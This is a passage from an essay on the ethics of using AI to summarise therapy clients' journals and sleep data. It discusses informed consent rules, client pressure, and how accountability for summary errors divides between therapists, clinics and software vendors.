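The Illinois law's consent rule applies when someone records or transcribes a therapy session. Before using AI for supplementary support in that situation, the therapist must tell the client in writing that she will use it and for what purpose, and the client must agree. The rule might not cover a summary based on journals and sleep data, even though a journal can be as private as anything the client says in a session.

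Psychologists choosing AI tools can use APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026), a preliminary guide, to check whether a product comes with guidance on informed consent or a sample consent form. The Australian Psychological Society (APS) treats consent as specific and ongoing in its guidelines. On that view, a client who agreed to an AI transcript of his sessions hasn't agreed to a summary of his journal, and he can change his mind about either.

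To make a real choice, Elias would need to know which of his records go into the software, which company processes them, and how long it keeps them. Johnson and colleagues note that Australian privacy law gives health information extra protection, and that official guidance advises against entering sensitive information into publicly available AI tools. Several of the clinicians they interviewed didn't know what happened to information after they entered it, so they would have struggled to explain it to a client.

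A client should also know whether his therapist reads his entries or only the summary. If he writes late at night that nothing will ever get better, he may assume that she will see it before the next session. If she might not, she should tell him so and explain whom to contact in a crisis.

Three of the 12 Australian interviewees mentioned clients who were uncomfortable with AI or didn't consent to it. One therapist interviewed by Kuang and colleagues asked for consent before recording a session, then edited the AI's note before adding it to the client's record.

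A client can only refuse in practice if therapy can continue without the software. The therapist can read the entries herself or ask about the homework in session, which all 27 therapists in Wang and colleagues' survey already did. But a client may still find it hard to say no to someone whose help he needs. Gavazzi cites a similar warning in the APA's workplace guide, that consent is a weak safeguard when an employer asks for it. A therapist can reduce the pressure by asking before she turns the summaries on and by making clear that the client's care doesn't depend on the answer.

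Elias might also agree to a summary of his sleep but want to keep his journal out of it. The software would have to show that he withheld the journal. If the summary showed only "No data", his therapist might conclude he hadn't done his homework.

### Who answers for an error

An ordinary homework summary may escape the strictest product rules in both Europe and the United States, but the therapist's professional duties still apply, so in practice much of the burden falls on her. Under the APS guidelines, psychologists remain fully responsible for their services, including any output generated by technology. In an article about the guidelines, an academic at Adelaide University warns that AI scribes now suggest "next steps" for clients, which can give generic suggestions false authority and make it less clear who is accountable.

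There are good reasons to hold the therapist responsible. She knows Elias and decides what to do with the summary, and any complaint he made to a licensing board would be about her. She is also often the last person who can stop an error from reaching him. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to check it. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the APA, also considers human accountability essential and calls for evaluating AI output critically, though its report is not APA policy.

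But it seems unfair to hold a therapist responsible for things she can't control. She didn't choose the model, write its instructions or decide which entries the software retrieves. *The Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026) describes accountability as shared between psychologists and other stakeholders. A company that sells summaries as a way to avoid reading the records, but requires therapists to verify every statement against those records, is making them do the work it promised to save them.

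Employers can also make therapists responsible for checking summaries without giving them time to do it. According to Gavazzi, organisations rarely count the labour of checking and correcting AI output. Suppose a therapist receives 20 summaries a week and needs five minutes to review each one, or 100 minutes in total. If her clinic assumes that the software has freed this time and books two more 50-minute sessions, she no longer has time for the reviews. Some of the therapists interviewed by Kuang and colleagues also feared pressure from insurers, who might promote AI as a cheaper and quicker option.

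The two positions conflict less if responsibility for the record is separated from responsibility for the software. For example, an update might cause the software to drop every journal entry written after midnight, including one in which a client, Elias, wrote that he saw no way forward. When his therapist found out, she would have to correct his record and talk to him about the entry. If she had time to read his journal but signed the summary without opening it, she would also be responsible for that. But she could not have been expected to test the update. The company could have tested it before release, and only the company can warn every other therapist whose clients write at night.

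If the work is shared, agreeing in advance who does what helps to keep people from assuming that someone else is responsible. A clinic could require its supplier to report known error rates and announce changes to the model. The clinic could also set aside time for review and name someone to receive reports of errors. Kuang and colleagues recommend that developers let clinicians review, edit and delete output before use, and that developers show them what the model was responding to and what it left out.

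The signature could also be more specific. Instead of clicking "reviewed", Elias's therapist could record that she read all of this week's journal entries and checked the claim about sleep against the chart, but did not check the statement about the past six months. A colleague who took over his care would then know which parts of the summary she had checked against the records.
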